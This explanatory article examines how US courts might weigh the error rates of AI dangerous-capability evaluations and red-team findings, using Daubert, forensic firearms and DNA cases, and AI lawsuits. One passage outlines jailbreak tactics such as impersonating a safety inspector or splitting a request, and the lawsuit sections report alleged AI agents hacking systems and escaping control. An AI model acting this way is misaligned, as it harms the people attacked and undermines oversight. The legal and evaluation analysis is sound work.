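# Error rates of dangerous capability evaluations and red-team findings as court evidence

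## What is being tested, and why would a court ask how often the test is wrong?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. Most of the models tested are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In red teaming, a related practice, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully and record where they succeed. The companies that build the most advanced models do both kinds of testing and also bring in government institutes and independent testing groups.

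The results may end up in court. State governments and private groups in the US are suing AI developers over what their models have done or might do, and either side may want an expert witness to explain what a model is capable of. Most US courts would screen that witness under the Daubert standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. Under this standard, a judge may consider, among other factors, how often the expert's method gives a wrong answer.

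### From a threat to a score

In a hypothetical evaluation, a developer is about to release a model and worries that it would let someone with little skill break into a mid-sized company's network. Few companies would allow a test on their own network, so the evaluators write 40 tasks that stand in for parts of the job, such as finding a flaw in a web server, recovering a password from a file, or moving from one machine to another. Each task is set up on an isolated computer with a short hidden string, which the model can obtain only by solving the task.

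Next, the evaluators run the model with a command line, some standard hacking tools and a program that feeds the result of each command back to the model so that it can choose the next one. They limit each attempt to, say, two hours. Because the model's outputs involve random sampling, it may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another, so they let it try each task five times, for 200 attempts in total.

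A grader then decides which attempts count as successes. Here a few lines of code can do this by checking whether the output contains the secret string. If the threat were biological and the tasks asked for written laboratory advice, the grader would have to be a trained person or a second language model that compares the answers with a marking scheme.

Suppose the grader marks 116 of the 200 attempts (58%) as successes. The developer had written down beforehand that it would treat the model as dangerous and add safeguards before release if the rate was 50% or more, so the model is over the threshold. But the worry was about a burglar and a company, and an opposing lawyer will quickly notice the gap between that real-world danger and the 40 puzzles meant to measure it.

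What outside testers can learn about a model depends largely on how much access the developer gives them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels. With black-box access, testers can question the model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its next words. White-box access gives testers a full view of the internals and lets them train the model further. Outside evaluators usually get black-box access, for days rather than weeks. The testing group Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

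Testers who get no access before release have to use the commercial product. Its safeguards can hide what the underlying model is able to do, and query limits may leave too few results for a statistically significant finding. Charnock and colleagues also argue for stable access, which would let outsiders keep testing a model after the developer has replaced it. This would matter in litigation because a defendant's expert who wants to repeat the plaintiff's test two years later needs the old model, and the developer may have retired it.

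### From an attack to a finding

A red-team exercise starts from a list of, say, 100 harmful goals, such as getting directions for making a nerve agent or a batch of fraudulent emails to pensioners. The developer has trained the model to refuse all of these, and the red team tries to get round the refusals. One member might claim to be a safety inspector, another might break the request into harmless-looking parts, and a third might use a program to generate thousands of variations and keep the ones that work. Unlike the evaluators, who use fixed puzzles, the attackers learn from every refusal and change their approach. A grader reads the replies and decides which are harmful enough to count.

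The exercise can yield a finding or an attack success rate. A finding is a single transcript in which the model produced something it should have refused to produce. The attack success rate is the share of goals that the grader judged the red team to have achieved.

A red-team finding and an attack success rate support quite different testimony. If the transcript is genuine and the grader read it correctly, a finding establishes that the model did what the transcript shows at least once, and no statistical argument can refute that. But the transcript doesn't show whether the attacker succeeded on the third try or the thirty-thousandth. A rate compares successes with a known total, and its value depends on how hard the team tried. The same model might score 4% if the attackers get one attempt per goal and 60% if they get a thousand. An expert needs only the finding to testify that somebody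 got the model to describe a nerve agent. To testify that ordinary criminals will often manage it, the expert needs a rate from attacks that resemble what ordinary criminals would do.

### The judge as gatekeeper

Most trial witnesses describe what they saw, but experts may also give opinions. Jurors are badly placed to tell a sound scientific opinion from a confident one, so American law has the judge review expert testimony first. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual written for federal judges, traces how that review has changed. In 1923, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of lie-detector evidence in *Frye v. United States* because the technique had not gained general acceptance among scientists. For seventy years most courts followed that test, which let judges rely largely on whether scientists in the relevant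 field accepted a technique instead of evaluating the science themselves.

*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* ended this in the federal courts. The plaintiffs said that Bendectin, a drug against nausea in pregnancy, had caused birth defects, and the trial judge had kept out their expert because scientists did not generally accept such methods for proving causation. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance could no longer be the only test. Trial judges now had to satisfy themselves that the method was reliable, a duty which, Chief Justice Rehnquist complained in dissent, would turn them into "amateur scientists". The majority offered five factors as a guide:

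1. whether anyone has tested the theory or technique, or could test it;
2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential rate of error;
4. whether standards and controls exist for using it, and whether practitioners keep to them;
5. how far the scientific community accepts it.

The binding text is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which rule-makers rewrote in 2000 to take in *Daubert* and amended again with effect from 1 December 2023. Under the current wording, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces reproduces, a qualified expert may give an opinion if the party offering it shows the court that four things are "more likely than not":

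- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) reliable principles and methods produced it;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The phrase "more likely than not" was the main point of the 2023 amendment. The evidence rules committee worked on the amendment for six years, according to the committee's reporter in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Many judges had been leaving it to the jury to weigh a thin factual basis or a sloppy application of a good method. The National Academies call those decisions highly problematic because the judges largely gave up their gatekeeping role. Whoever offers the expert bears the burden, but the judge does not have to make findings unless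 the other side objects. Once the judge admits the evidence, any further challenge concerns only how much weight it deserves.

The amendment also changed part (d) to stop experts from claiming more than their method can support. In an earlier case of the kind the committee had in mind, a witness told the jury exactly where a defendant's phone was, although the technology could place it only within a general area. An AI expert could make the same mistake with the 58% from the invented evaluation by claiming that the model can break into any company.

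The error rate is one of five factors in a list the Court called flexible. Six years later, in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*, the Court said that the factors do not necessarily apply to every expert or in every case. No set error rate disqualifies a method, and courts have admitted some techniques whose error rates nobody had measured. But *Kumho* also extended the judge's scrutiny to experts who rely on experience rather than science. The Court's example was a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff. A veteran red-teamer who says that a model "feels" easy to break is in much the same position, and a judge could fairly ask how often such impressions have turned out wrong.

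Two other decisions bear on AI evaluations. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts blamed industrial chemicals for a man's lung cancer, relying in part on a study in which infant mice had developed a different cancer. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of their testimony, citing an "analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. A court could raise the same objection to using results from forty puzzles to predict an attack on a company network, although the gap there may be smaller. In the second decision, the appeals court that reconsidered *Daubert* gave credit to research that scientists had done independently of the lawsuit and looked harder at work done for it. This favours tests that a developer ran in order to decide on a release over tests that a plaintiff's lawyer commissioned, although a court can still admit commissioned tests if they have other objective support.

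A judge can admit an expert's testimony without deciding that the expert is right, so two experts with sound methods and opposite conclusions may both testify. Some states have kept the *Frye* test, under which the parties would argue about whether the field accepts capability evaluations. Error rates would matter only as a reason for the field to accept or reject them.

### Two ways of being wrong

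A test for a dangerous capability has two error rates because it can be wrong in two ways. It can give a false alarm, which is a report of a capability or harm that is not there, or a false reassurance, which is a failure to find one that is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that evaluators examine 100 models, and somebody knows for certain that 20 have the capability and 80 do not.

| | Model has the capability (20) | Model lacks the capability (80) |
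|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators report the capability** | 12 correct | 2 false alarms |
| **Evaluators report no capability** | 8 false reassurances | 78 correct |

The evaluators classified 90 of the 100 models correctly (12 dangerous and 78 harmless), so their lawyer can truthfully call the method 90% accurate. They wrongly flagged 2 of the 80 harmless models (2.5%), but they passed 8 of the 20 dangerous ones (40%).

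Now take a second team, which catches 19 of the 20 dangerous models but also wrongly flags 9 of the 80 harmless ones. It gets 19 plus 71 models right, so it is also 90% accurate. Its false reassurance rate is 5% and its false alarm rate is about 11%. A developer who wants to show that its model is safe would be foolish to rely on the first team, despite its 90% accuracy, and a plaintiff who wants to show danger would have more false alarms to explain with the second. If only 10 models in 100 were dangerous, a team could be 90% accurate without running any tests, by declaring every model safe.

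The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many of the tested models are dangerous. Of the 28 models that the second team flagged, 9 were harmless, about a third. If the same team, with the same two error rates, examined 1,000 models of which only 20 were dangerous, it would flag about 129, and most of them, about 110, would be harmless. So a court given an "error rate" has to ask which error it counts, and out of what total.

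Charnock and colleagues argue that better access would reduce both kinds of error. Deeper access can reveal capabilities that questioning alone would miss, and extra time lets evaluators repeat and debug their tests before they raise an alarm. But all the calculations above assume we know which models truly have the capability, and no one can establish that for the newest models.

### Where the evidence could come up

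Product liability is the most obvious setting. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists strict liability, negligence, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance among the claims. An evaluation could be evidence of whether the product was dangerous. It could also be evidence of what the company knew, and the Florida Attorney General's complaint alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies. The test's accuracy matters much less for this second use, because an alarming internal result would be evidence of the company's knowledge even if the test later turned out to be wrong.

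In September the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the motion cites incidents involving the company's AI agents, including a breach at the AI company Hugging Face and attempted hacks of US government websites. Because these are events rather than test scores, the state can prove they occurred without an error rate. Showing what the next model would do is harder, and the parties may well use evaluations for that.

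The broadest case so far began on 12 November 2026, when Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs want a court order under California's laws against unfair business practices that would bar further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They rely on past incidents and on warnings from the companies' own leaders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint alleges five unlawful practices, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers and systems that can escape their developers' control. Dangerous capability evaluations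 try to find out whether a given model can do either.

Evaluations could also reach court through the enforcement of laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. California passed such a law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and forbids them to make materially false statements about those risks. If the state accused a company of breaking the law, the company's own evaluations would be natural exhibits. Claims Journal reports that the eight states that sued OpenAI under other laws in October 2026 want an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. It is hard to see how anyone could comply with or enforce such an order without tests.

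While the Florida and November suits remain in state court, state rules on expert testimony govern them, not Rule 702. The November suit is in San Francisco Superior Court (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), and a federal judge returned Florida's suit to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida's supreme court adopted the Daubert standard in 2019. California's adopted a version of *Frye* for new scientific techniques in 1976, and in 2012 it also gave trial judges a gatekeeping duty. Rule 702 does govern federal cases, such as a suit against the chatbot maker Character Technologies and Google that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, lists as active in the Eastern District of Texas.

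On 13 November Florida's motion was still pending, and Bot Mutiny had found no reported ruling in the San Francisco case. A judge who has to rule on a capability evaluation will find few earlier decisions to follow. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), written for the same judges' manual, describes the case law on AI in general as limited and warns that even when there is more of it, courts will have to examine each system on its own facts.

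No special rule is on the way either. The evidence rules committee drafted a Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers in place of an expert's opinion, but decided in May 2026 not to move the draft forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any version at least three years off. The draft concerned AI output used as expert evidence, whereas a capability evaluation tests the AI system itself. When a language model grades the evaluation, though, the grader's output comes close to serving as an expert's opinion too.

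## How have courts treated error rates that are unknown or high?

Since *Daubert* sets no numerical limit, a court may let an expert testify even if the expert cannot give an error rate. In May 2016 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted testimony from a DNA analyst who had identified a defendant as the likely main source of the DNA on three dust masks. According to Lexis Legal News (2016), the analyst had said the process had no known error rate and no accepted procedure for determining one.

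That ruling was not unusual. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, an article for judges, rejects the claim that tests from the past few decades give a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods that US courts have admitted.

*The Hidden Daubert Factor* (John Meixner and Shari Seidman Diamond, 2014) examines how federal trial judges use the error-rate factor. Judges seldom discussed a numerical rate. Far more often, they discussed ways the expert's method could go wrong, such as too small a sample, without quantifying them. Their assessment of these weaknesses, which Meixner and Diamond call an implicit error rate, was closely related to whether they let the expert testify. An expert on AI evaluations who has no overall error rate may therefore still be allowed to testify, but should expect questions about every known source of error.

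### Fingerprints, firearms and black-box studies

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists advising President Obama, tried to estimate the error rates of several forensic methods. Fingerprint and firearms examiners compare marks by eye and decide whether they come from the same source. Nobody can check such a judgement by inspecting a formula, so the council wanted black-box studies, in which organisers who know the true answers give examiners samples to judge and count the mistakes.

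The council also wanted experts to report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, roughly the highest error rate compatible with a study's results, as well as the rate the study observed. For fingerprints, it put that upper bound at 1 false match in 306 based on an FBI study and 1 in 18 based on a study by a Florida police laboratory. For firearms, it found only one properly designed study. For-Sci-Law (2016), a blog on forensic science and law by the legal scholar David Kaye, quotes the council's figures from that study as 1 in 66, with an upper bound of 1 in 46.

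The upper bound on an error rate depends partly on the amount of testing. A small study can produce a high upper bound even for an excellent method, and PCAST acknowledged in an addendum that study size affects the bound. Kaye also objected to how the council computed and interpreted its intervals, which, he wrote on For-Sci-Law, had led others to claim a very large error rate for fingerprints. Lawyers make a different mistake when they present a 95% confidence interval as the error rate that courts consider under *Daubert*. As Schachtman Law's *Judicial Control of the Rate of Error in Expert Witness Testimony* explains, such an interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for bad study design.

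The firearms figure of 1 in 66 comes from a 2014 study by the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory. The organisers fired cartridge cases from 25 new handguns of the same model and sent 15 sets to each of 218 examiners. In 2,180 comparisons, the cases came from different guns. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 22 of these and answered "inconclusive" in 735, so the false alarm rate depends on how the inconclusive answers are counted.

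| Treatment of the 735 inconclusive answers | Calculation | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | 22 ÷ 2,180 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22 ÷ 1,445 | 1.5% (1 in 66) |
| Count them as errors | 757 ÷ 2,180 | 34.7% |

Each of these has some merit. An examiner who cannot tell should say so, and an inconclusive answer does not directly link a defendant to a murder weapon. But the examiners knew they would not lose marks for answering "inconclusive", so they could safely give that answer in every hard comparison. If they are more willing to commit to an answer in real cases, where police officers are waiting for one, the study's low error rate does not apply to those cases.

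Error rates also varied widely between examiners. Five of them made 20 of the 22 false matches. The totals average ten non-matching sets per examiner, so those five were wrong about 40% of the time and everyone else about once in a thousand. A court hearing from one examiner would want to know which group the witness belongs to, which it can't learn from the study's average.

Kaye also noted that laboratories usually have a second examiner check a match, so a false match gets through only if both examiners err. The chance of that is 1.52% multiplied by itself, which is about 0.023%, or roughly 1 in 4,300, but only if the two examiners work independently.

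Missing answers can instead make a published error rate too low. Some examiners skip samples or drop out of a study, and the usual calculation ignores the missing answers, even though the examiners who drop out may be more likely to make mistakes. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Non-response Models for Error Rates in Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2023), Khan and Carriquiry modelled this and calculated that a published rate as low as 0.4% could really be at least 8.4%, even with inconclusive answers counted as correct.

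The Department of Justice, whose prosecutors rely on these methods, rejected much of the council's approach. It denied that black-box studies are the only way to establish an error rate, or that a valid study must meet every item on one fixed list of design criteria. Another response, on the department's website, summarizes the council's test as at least two black-box studies and an error rate below 5%. The 5% figure has not become a legal limit, and the council itself said in the addendum that the acceptable rate depends on the context.

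### The Maryland firearms case

The argument over inconclusive answers reached Maryland's highest court in the case of Kobina Abruquah, whom a jury had convicted of murdering his roommate. A firearms examiner had told the jury, without qualification, that four bullets and a fragment came from Abruquah's revolver. Maryland had adopted the Daubert standard in 2020. In *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, Chief Justice Fader (2023) wrote for a four-to-three majority that the examiner should not have given that opinion without qualification.

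In one study that supported the state's case, 697 examiners linked 10,447 of 10,455 bullets to the right pistol barrel and made no false matches. But this was a closed-set study, in which every bullet had a match in the set and the examiners knew it, whereas in casework the right gun may be missing.

Ames Laboratory had finished a second and harder study in 2020, with 173 examiners and sets that might contain no match. The false match rate for bullets was 0.7%, again with inconclusive answers treated as acceptable. One of the three kinds of inconclusive answer meant that the examiner had seen almost enough agreement to declare a match. Counting just those answers as false matches would raise the rate to 10.13%. A defence expert, the law dean David Faigman, counted every inconclusive answer as an error and got an error rate of 53% for bullets.

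The majority looked at whether the examiners' use of "inconclusive" made sense, rather than choosing among these figures. Examiners gave that answer for 65.3% of the non-matching bullet sets but only 20.5% of the matching ones, and almost never in the closed-set studies. Fader reasoned that these rates should have varied less if examiners were simply reporting that a bullet carried too few marks.

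The second Ames study also tested consistency. The organisers gave examiners the same sets again without telling them, and later gave the sets to other examiners.

| Bullet sets | Same examiner gave the same answer | A second examiner gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 79.0% | 67.8% |
| Non-matching | 64.7% | 30.9% |

These figures damaged the state's case when compared with the testimony of its witness James Hamby, a firearms examiner with nearly fifty years in the field. He said that a second examiner reviews every match and that he had never known one to disagree with the first. He seems to have meant this as praise, but the reviewer knows what the first examiner concluded. Examiners in the study did not know each other's conclusions, and they often disagreed. The majority took Hamby's testimony as a strong sign that the study results did not represent real casework. A reviewer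 who knows the first result would also do little to lower the error rate to the 1 in 4,300 that independent checking might have achieved.

Accuracy also varied with the type of gun. Examiners correctly matched 89.7% of the matching bullet sets from Beretta pistols and 56.6% of those from Rugers. The record contained almost no evidence of how accurate examiners would be with a Taurus revolver.

Fader called the low false match rate "by far the most persuasive" evidence for admitting the testimony, but the majority held that the record did not show the rate to be reliable for casework. Even if the true rate were no higher than 2.6%, he wrote, a court would have to consider the testimony's effect on the trial. An expert's estimate of a culprit's height leaves room for doubt, while testimony that the bullet in the victim came from the defendant's gun may settle the case.

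The court sent the case back for a new trial, but examiners may still testify that the marks on a bullet are consistent with those from a particular gun. Kaye's *Maryland Supreme Court Resists "Unqualified" Firearms-toolmark Testimony* (For-Sci-Law, 2023) reports that this was the first state supreme court to hold unequivocally that examiners may not say a bullet came from a particular gun without a disclaimer, although the judges did not say what the disclaimer should contain.

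Justice Steven Gould dissented. In a passage quoted in The Baltimore Sun's *Md. Supreme Court imposes limits on ballistics evidence* (2023), he wrote that the court needs to know how reliable examiners are when they declare a match or rule one out, and that the record showed they are highly reliable. AFTE, the firearm examiners' association, found his analysis of the studies persuasive. He has a point, because jurors don't convict anyone on an inconclusive answer. But his argument works only if examiners answer "inconclusive" as readily in real cases as they do in studies, and nobody had shown that.

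In a later opinion from Maryland Courts, appeal judges reversed a Baltimore man's convictions for murder and conspiracy because the jury had heard ballistics testimony that *Abruquah* ruled out. In August 2025, another Maryland appeal failed because the examiner had said only that a single unknown firearm "could not be excluded" as the source, as Mealey's reported in *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025). Similar wording would suit much testimony about AI models. An evaluator could report only that a model's results are consistent with an ability to attack company networks.

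### DNA software

Federal courts have been more willing to accept evidence from computer programs that interpret mixed DNA. When several people have touched a gun, the mixture of their DNA is often too complex for an analyst to interpret by eye. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed DNA is if the suspect contributed to it than if some random person did. The ratio is not the probability that the suspect touched the gun or is guilty.

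Daniel Gissantaner, a felon, was accused of illegally possessing a pistol. The DNA analysis program STRmix attributed 7% of a DNA mixture to him, about eight or nine cells, with a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1. The trial judge excluded the result. Her main concern was whether the Michigan State Police laboratory had validated the program for such small amounts of DNA. The laboratory said it had run similar mixtures, but its data did not include false alarm rates for them.

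The Sixth Circuit reversed in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). Judge Sutton noted that scientists can test STRmix by mixing DNA from known people and seeing whom it identifies. In one peer-reviewed study, they compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people who had not contributed to them, and STRmix correctly excluded those people 99.1% of the time. Most of its errors came with low likelihood ratios, far below 49 million. Sutton wrote that if the government did not have the laboratory's error rates, the defence could raise the gap in cross-examination.

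So the court accepted a good error rate from one study in place of the missing one from the laboratory that did the work. This was easier to accept because the court had other reasons to trust the program at low levels, including validation data from the FBI and 31 independent laboratories. Sutton also did not require the studies to be written by people independent of the developer, provided that other scientists had reviewed them. AI companies that publish evaluations of their own models could cite him on this point if they submit the work to a journal first.

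The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, went further in March 2026. The program TrueAllele had produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion linking Hunter Anderson to a gun. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Judge Bove (2026) held that the government had shown the program to be "reliable enough", while acknowledging that it might not be perfect. A study by the developer's founder and Virginia's forensic laboratory had found a false alarm rate of 0.005%. The founder put the rate for human analysts at 2% to 6%.

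He also estimated that, with a likelihood ratio as high as Anderson's, the chance of error was about one in 146 trillion. Researchers can observe a rate of 0.005% by running enough comparisons and counting the errors. Observing one error in 146 trillion would take hundreds of trillions of comparisons, so that figure has to come from a model of how the program behaves. It doesn't account for swapped samples or typing errors, which are surely more common than that.

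Anderson's lawyers argued that the rates left out operator mistakes and faults in the code. Their expert testified that programmers make an average of six errors per thousand lines. Bove called this speculation because nobody had connected the average to an actual fault in TrueAllele. The defence also asked to see the program's source code, but the court refused because the defence already had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and a chance to run the program on the evidence and about 27,000 other DNA profiles. The court cared most that an opponent could test the program and try to prove it wrong. Opponents of an AI evaluation cannot do that once the developer has retired the model.

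*Anderson* does not guarantee admission for every such program. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit faulted a trial judge for admitting STRmix evidence without a Daubert hearing. The appeals court relied in part on a draft government report that raised doubts about complex mixtures containing little DNA. The final report dropped one of those concerns, as Bove pointed out, but kept a complaint that outsiders lacked the public data to assess the programs independently.

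Bove wrote that the Third Circuit concentrates on false positives when it considers error rates. That makes sense when the prosecution offers the evidence and the main danger is a wrongful conviction. An AI developer offering an evaluation as proof of safety would need the false negative rate, which is how often the evaluation misses a dangerous capability.

### Varying answers and missing failures

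Unlike the firearms and DNA cases, *Matter of Weber* involved a chatbot. In this dispute over a family trust in Saratoga County, New York, the expert Charles Ranson calculated what the trust had lost by keeping a property and used Microsoft's Copilot to check his figures. He could not remember what he had asked it, according to eDiscovery Today's *Judge Used Copilot to Check Expert's Work, Got 3 Different Answers* (2024).

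In *Matter of Weber*, Judge Schopf (2024) asked Copilot, on three different computers, what $250,000 placed in a particular investment fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070, $948,209 and $951,000, according to ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*, so the highest and lowest differed by about 0.3%. He accepted that the variations were not large, but thought that any variation called the chatbot's reliability into question. He ruled that lawyers must disclose the use of AI in preparing evidence, and that such evidence needs a *Frye* hearing before a court admits it, according to Rivkin Radler's *Courts Beginning to Set Standards for Evidence Relying upon Artificial Intelligence*.

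This standard is harsh, especially compared with *Abruquah*, where examiners changed their answers on a fifth or more of the sets and the court still let them testify about consistent marks. Schopf's experiment also measured only how far the answers differed from one another, so it could not have shown whether they were all wrong by the same amount. Still, his reaction suggests that a judge may distrust an evaluation in which a model scores 58% one day and 55% the next. Some variation is normal when testing a model, but an expert will have to explain that before opposing counsel raises it.

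A federal court in California dealt with variation on a much larger scale in *Concord v. Anthropic*. Concord and other music publishers, who are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, wanted records of users' prompts and Claude's answers. In March 2025, Magistrate Judge Van Keulen ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" from a six-month period and barred it from arguing later that the sample was unrepresentative (*Judge Van Keulen discovery order*, 2025). She had already suggested that both sides would have to accept good but imperfect results (*Tentative rulings in Concord Music v Anthropic*, 2025).

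The publishers and Anthropic could not agree on a sample size. The publishers wanted 24.5 million records, and Anthropic offered 1 million. According to *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025), both used a 95% confidence level, and the publishers were willing to adopt Anthropic's assumption that 0.006% of the records would be relevant. They disagreed about the margin of error. The publishers wanted to estimate the rate of relevant records to within 5% of its value, while Anthropic thought 25% was enough.

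For an event this rare, precision depends almost entirely on the number of relevant records found. The margin of error, as a share of the rate, is about 1.96 divided by the square root of that number.

| Sample size | Relevant records expected at 0.006% | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Anthropic's offer) | 60 | 25% |
| 5 million | 300 | 11% |
| 24.5 million (publishers' request) | 1,470 | 5% |

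At the hearing, the judge thought 25% was probably "too large" and indicated she would reject both sample sizes, according to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?*. She also warned that she might strike all or part of the declaration supporting Anthropic's figure because of a suspect citation. The parties ended up with a sample of 5 million. Another court later applied the *Concord* formula to OpenAI's chat records in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* and arrived at 5 million rows for each of two samples.

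These rulings concerned the exchange of evidence before trial, so they do not establish that an 11% margin would satisfy Rule 702. In them, the judge treated the margin of error as something to decide in advance and weigh against cost.

The second dispute in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic* matters more for red teaming. The publishers' investigators had prompted Claude to see whether it would produce lyrics, and Anthropic wanted to know about the attempts that had failed. The court at first refused, treating the prompts that the publishers were not relying on as lawyers' work product, which an opponent normally cannot see.

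That protection weakened as the publishers relied more on their investigation. In November 2025 the judge ordered them to disclose how many of their own prompts were in a set of 15,000, how many of those had produced lyrics and how many had failed or set off Claude's safeguards (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic*, 2025). On 18 December she required them to hand over all the prompts and outputs from their investigators and client witnesses after the suit began, including "negative as well as positive" results (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Split decision magistrate judge allows deposition of Anthropic CEO Amodei*, 2025). She reasoned that the publishers had put the investigation at issue and that Anthropic could not cross-examine properly without the failures. The prompts from before the suit stayed protected (eDiscovery Today, *Anthropic's Requests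 for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part*, 2026), though the publishers had to disclose how many there were.

A plaintiff who brings ten alarming transcripts to court may therefore have to reveal that it took ten thousand attempts to get them. The transcripts would still be genuine, but the jury would also know that the success rate was 0.1%. Red teams that expect to testify would benefit from logging every attempt from the start, unlike Ranson, who had no record to show and could not recall a single prompt.

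### AI output without an expert

The abandoned draft of Rule 707 would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to a machine's conclusions offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered the same conclusions from a human witness. An AI system's error rate would therefore have mattered just as an expert's does. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

The Justice Department opposed the draft in committee. Some critics thought judges could already handle the problem under existing rules. Others feared the rule would encourage what it was meant to control, because parties might decide they no longer needed an expert, which would leave the other side with nobody to cross-examine.

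An expert witness will usually present capability evaluations, so the loss of the rule changes little for this kind of evidence. When the expert relies on scores from an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs), Rule 702 already allows the court to ask whether the scores are sufficient data and whether the grading method is reliable.

### Admissibility, weight and the looser gates

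An error rate can affect whether the jury hears the evidence at all (admissibility) or how much the jury should believe it (weight). In *Gissantaner*, the appeals court treated the laboratory's missing error rates as a matter of weight, to be addressed in cross-examination. In *Abruquah*, the court kept the examiner's central claim from the jury because of doubts about a measured error rate of around 1%. The courts had different records before them, but it also mattered that the *Abruquah* examiner made a bolder claim, that a bullet came from a particular gun, without the partial statement of uncertainty that a likelihood ratio provides.

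The distinction matters less in a bench trial, where the judge who screens the experts also decides the facts. The Eleventh Circuit said in 2005 that judges have less need to screen evidence when they are screening it only for themselves. Rule 702 still applies, but judges often hear the expert first and decide afterwards how much weight to give the testimony. *Weber* was a bench trial, according to McGraw, Ayoub and Afzali, whose firm represented the trustee (*Garbage In, Garbage Out*, 2024).

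The suit that Public Citizen and others filed in San Francisco in November may well also be tried without a jury, because California's supreme court held in 2020 that judges decide claims under the state's unfair competition law. In that case, the judge could admit a questionable capability evaluation and then give it very little weight.

Courts also relax the rules of evidence when deciding on preliminary injunctions, which preserve the status quo until trial. The US Supreme Court observed in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that courts customarily grant them on less formal procedures and less complete evidence than a trial requires. Federal judges often consider material at this stage that they might exclude later. State rules govern Florida's request for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, but the time pressure is much the same. A judge who must decide within weeks whether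 to halt a model's development cannot wait for a black-box study.

Federal agencies have the most freedom to admit evidence. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency holding a formal hearing may receive any oral or documentary evidence and is expected to exclude only irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious evidence. Its order must still rest on reliable, probative and substantial evidence, and a company that loses can ask a court to check that it does. The company could then argue that the agency relied on a test whose error rate nobody had measured.

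## What counts as an error in a test for dangerous capability?

The organisers of a firearms study can count mistakes because they fired the guns themselves. Whether anyone could know the truth as surely for an AI evaluation depends on what the expert is claiming. Suppose a red team got a model to give instructions for growing a dangerous virus. An expert might tell the court any of the following:

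1. The model gave those instructions once.
2. It gives such instructions in 4% of attempts.
3. It can work out such instructions or, if the developer called the expert, it cannot.
4. It would materially help someone to cause harm.

The claim that a model once gave working instructions for growing a virus is false if somebody forged the transcript, a different model gave the answer, or the instructions would not work. A court can settle these questions with server logs and a virologist's testimony.

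An expert's claim that 4% of attempts succeed is false if the long-run share of successes is far from 4%. But that share depends on who is attacking and how hard they try, so the claim is neither true nor false until the expert specifies which attempts it covers.

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, provided the model did not guess the answer or repeat it from its training data. The claim that a model cannot do something is false if any prompt, tool or further training would bring out the ability, and testers can try only some of these. It may therefore be much easier for a plaintiff's expert to prove that a model has a capability than for a developer's expert to rule it out.

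The claim that a model would help someone is false if people who have the model do no better than similar people who don't. A model might answer every exam question correctly and still be no help if its users can't carry out the advice or would have found it on the web anyway.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Red-team reports often give a rate, which readers may take as a measure of how safe the model is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when such readings are justified. It begins with a threat model, which describes the attack that people are worried about. The threat model specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers have and how common each goal is, and what resources and knowledge the attackers can use.

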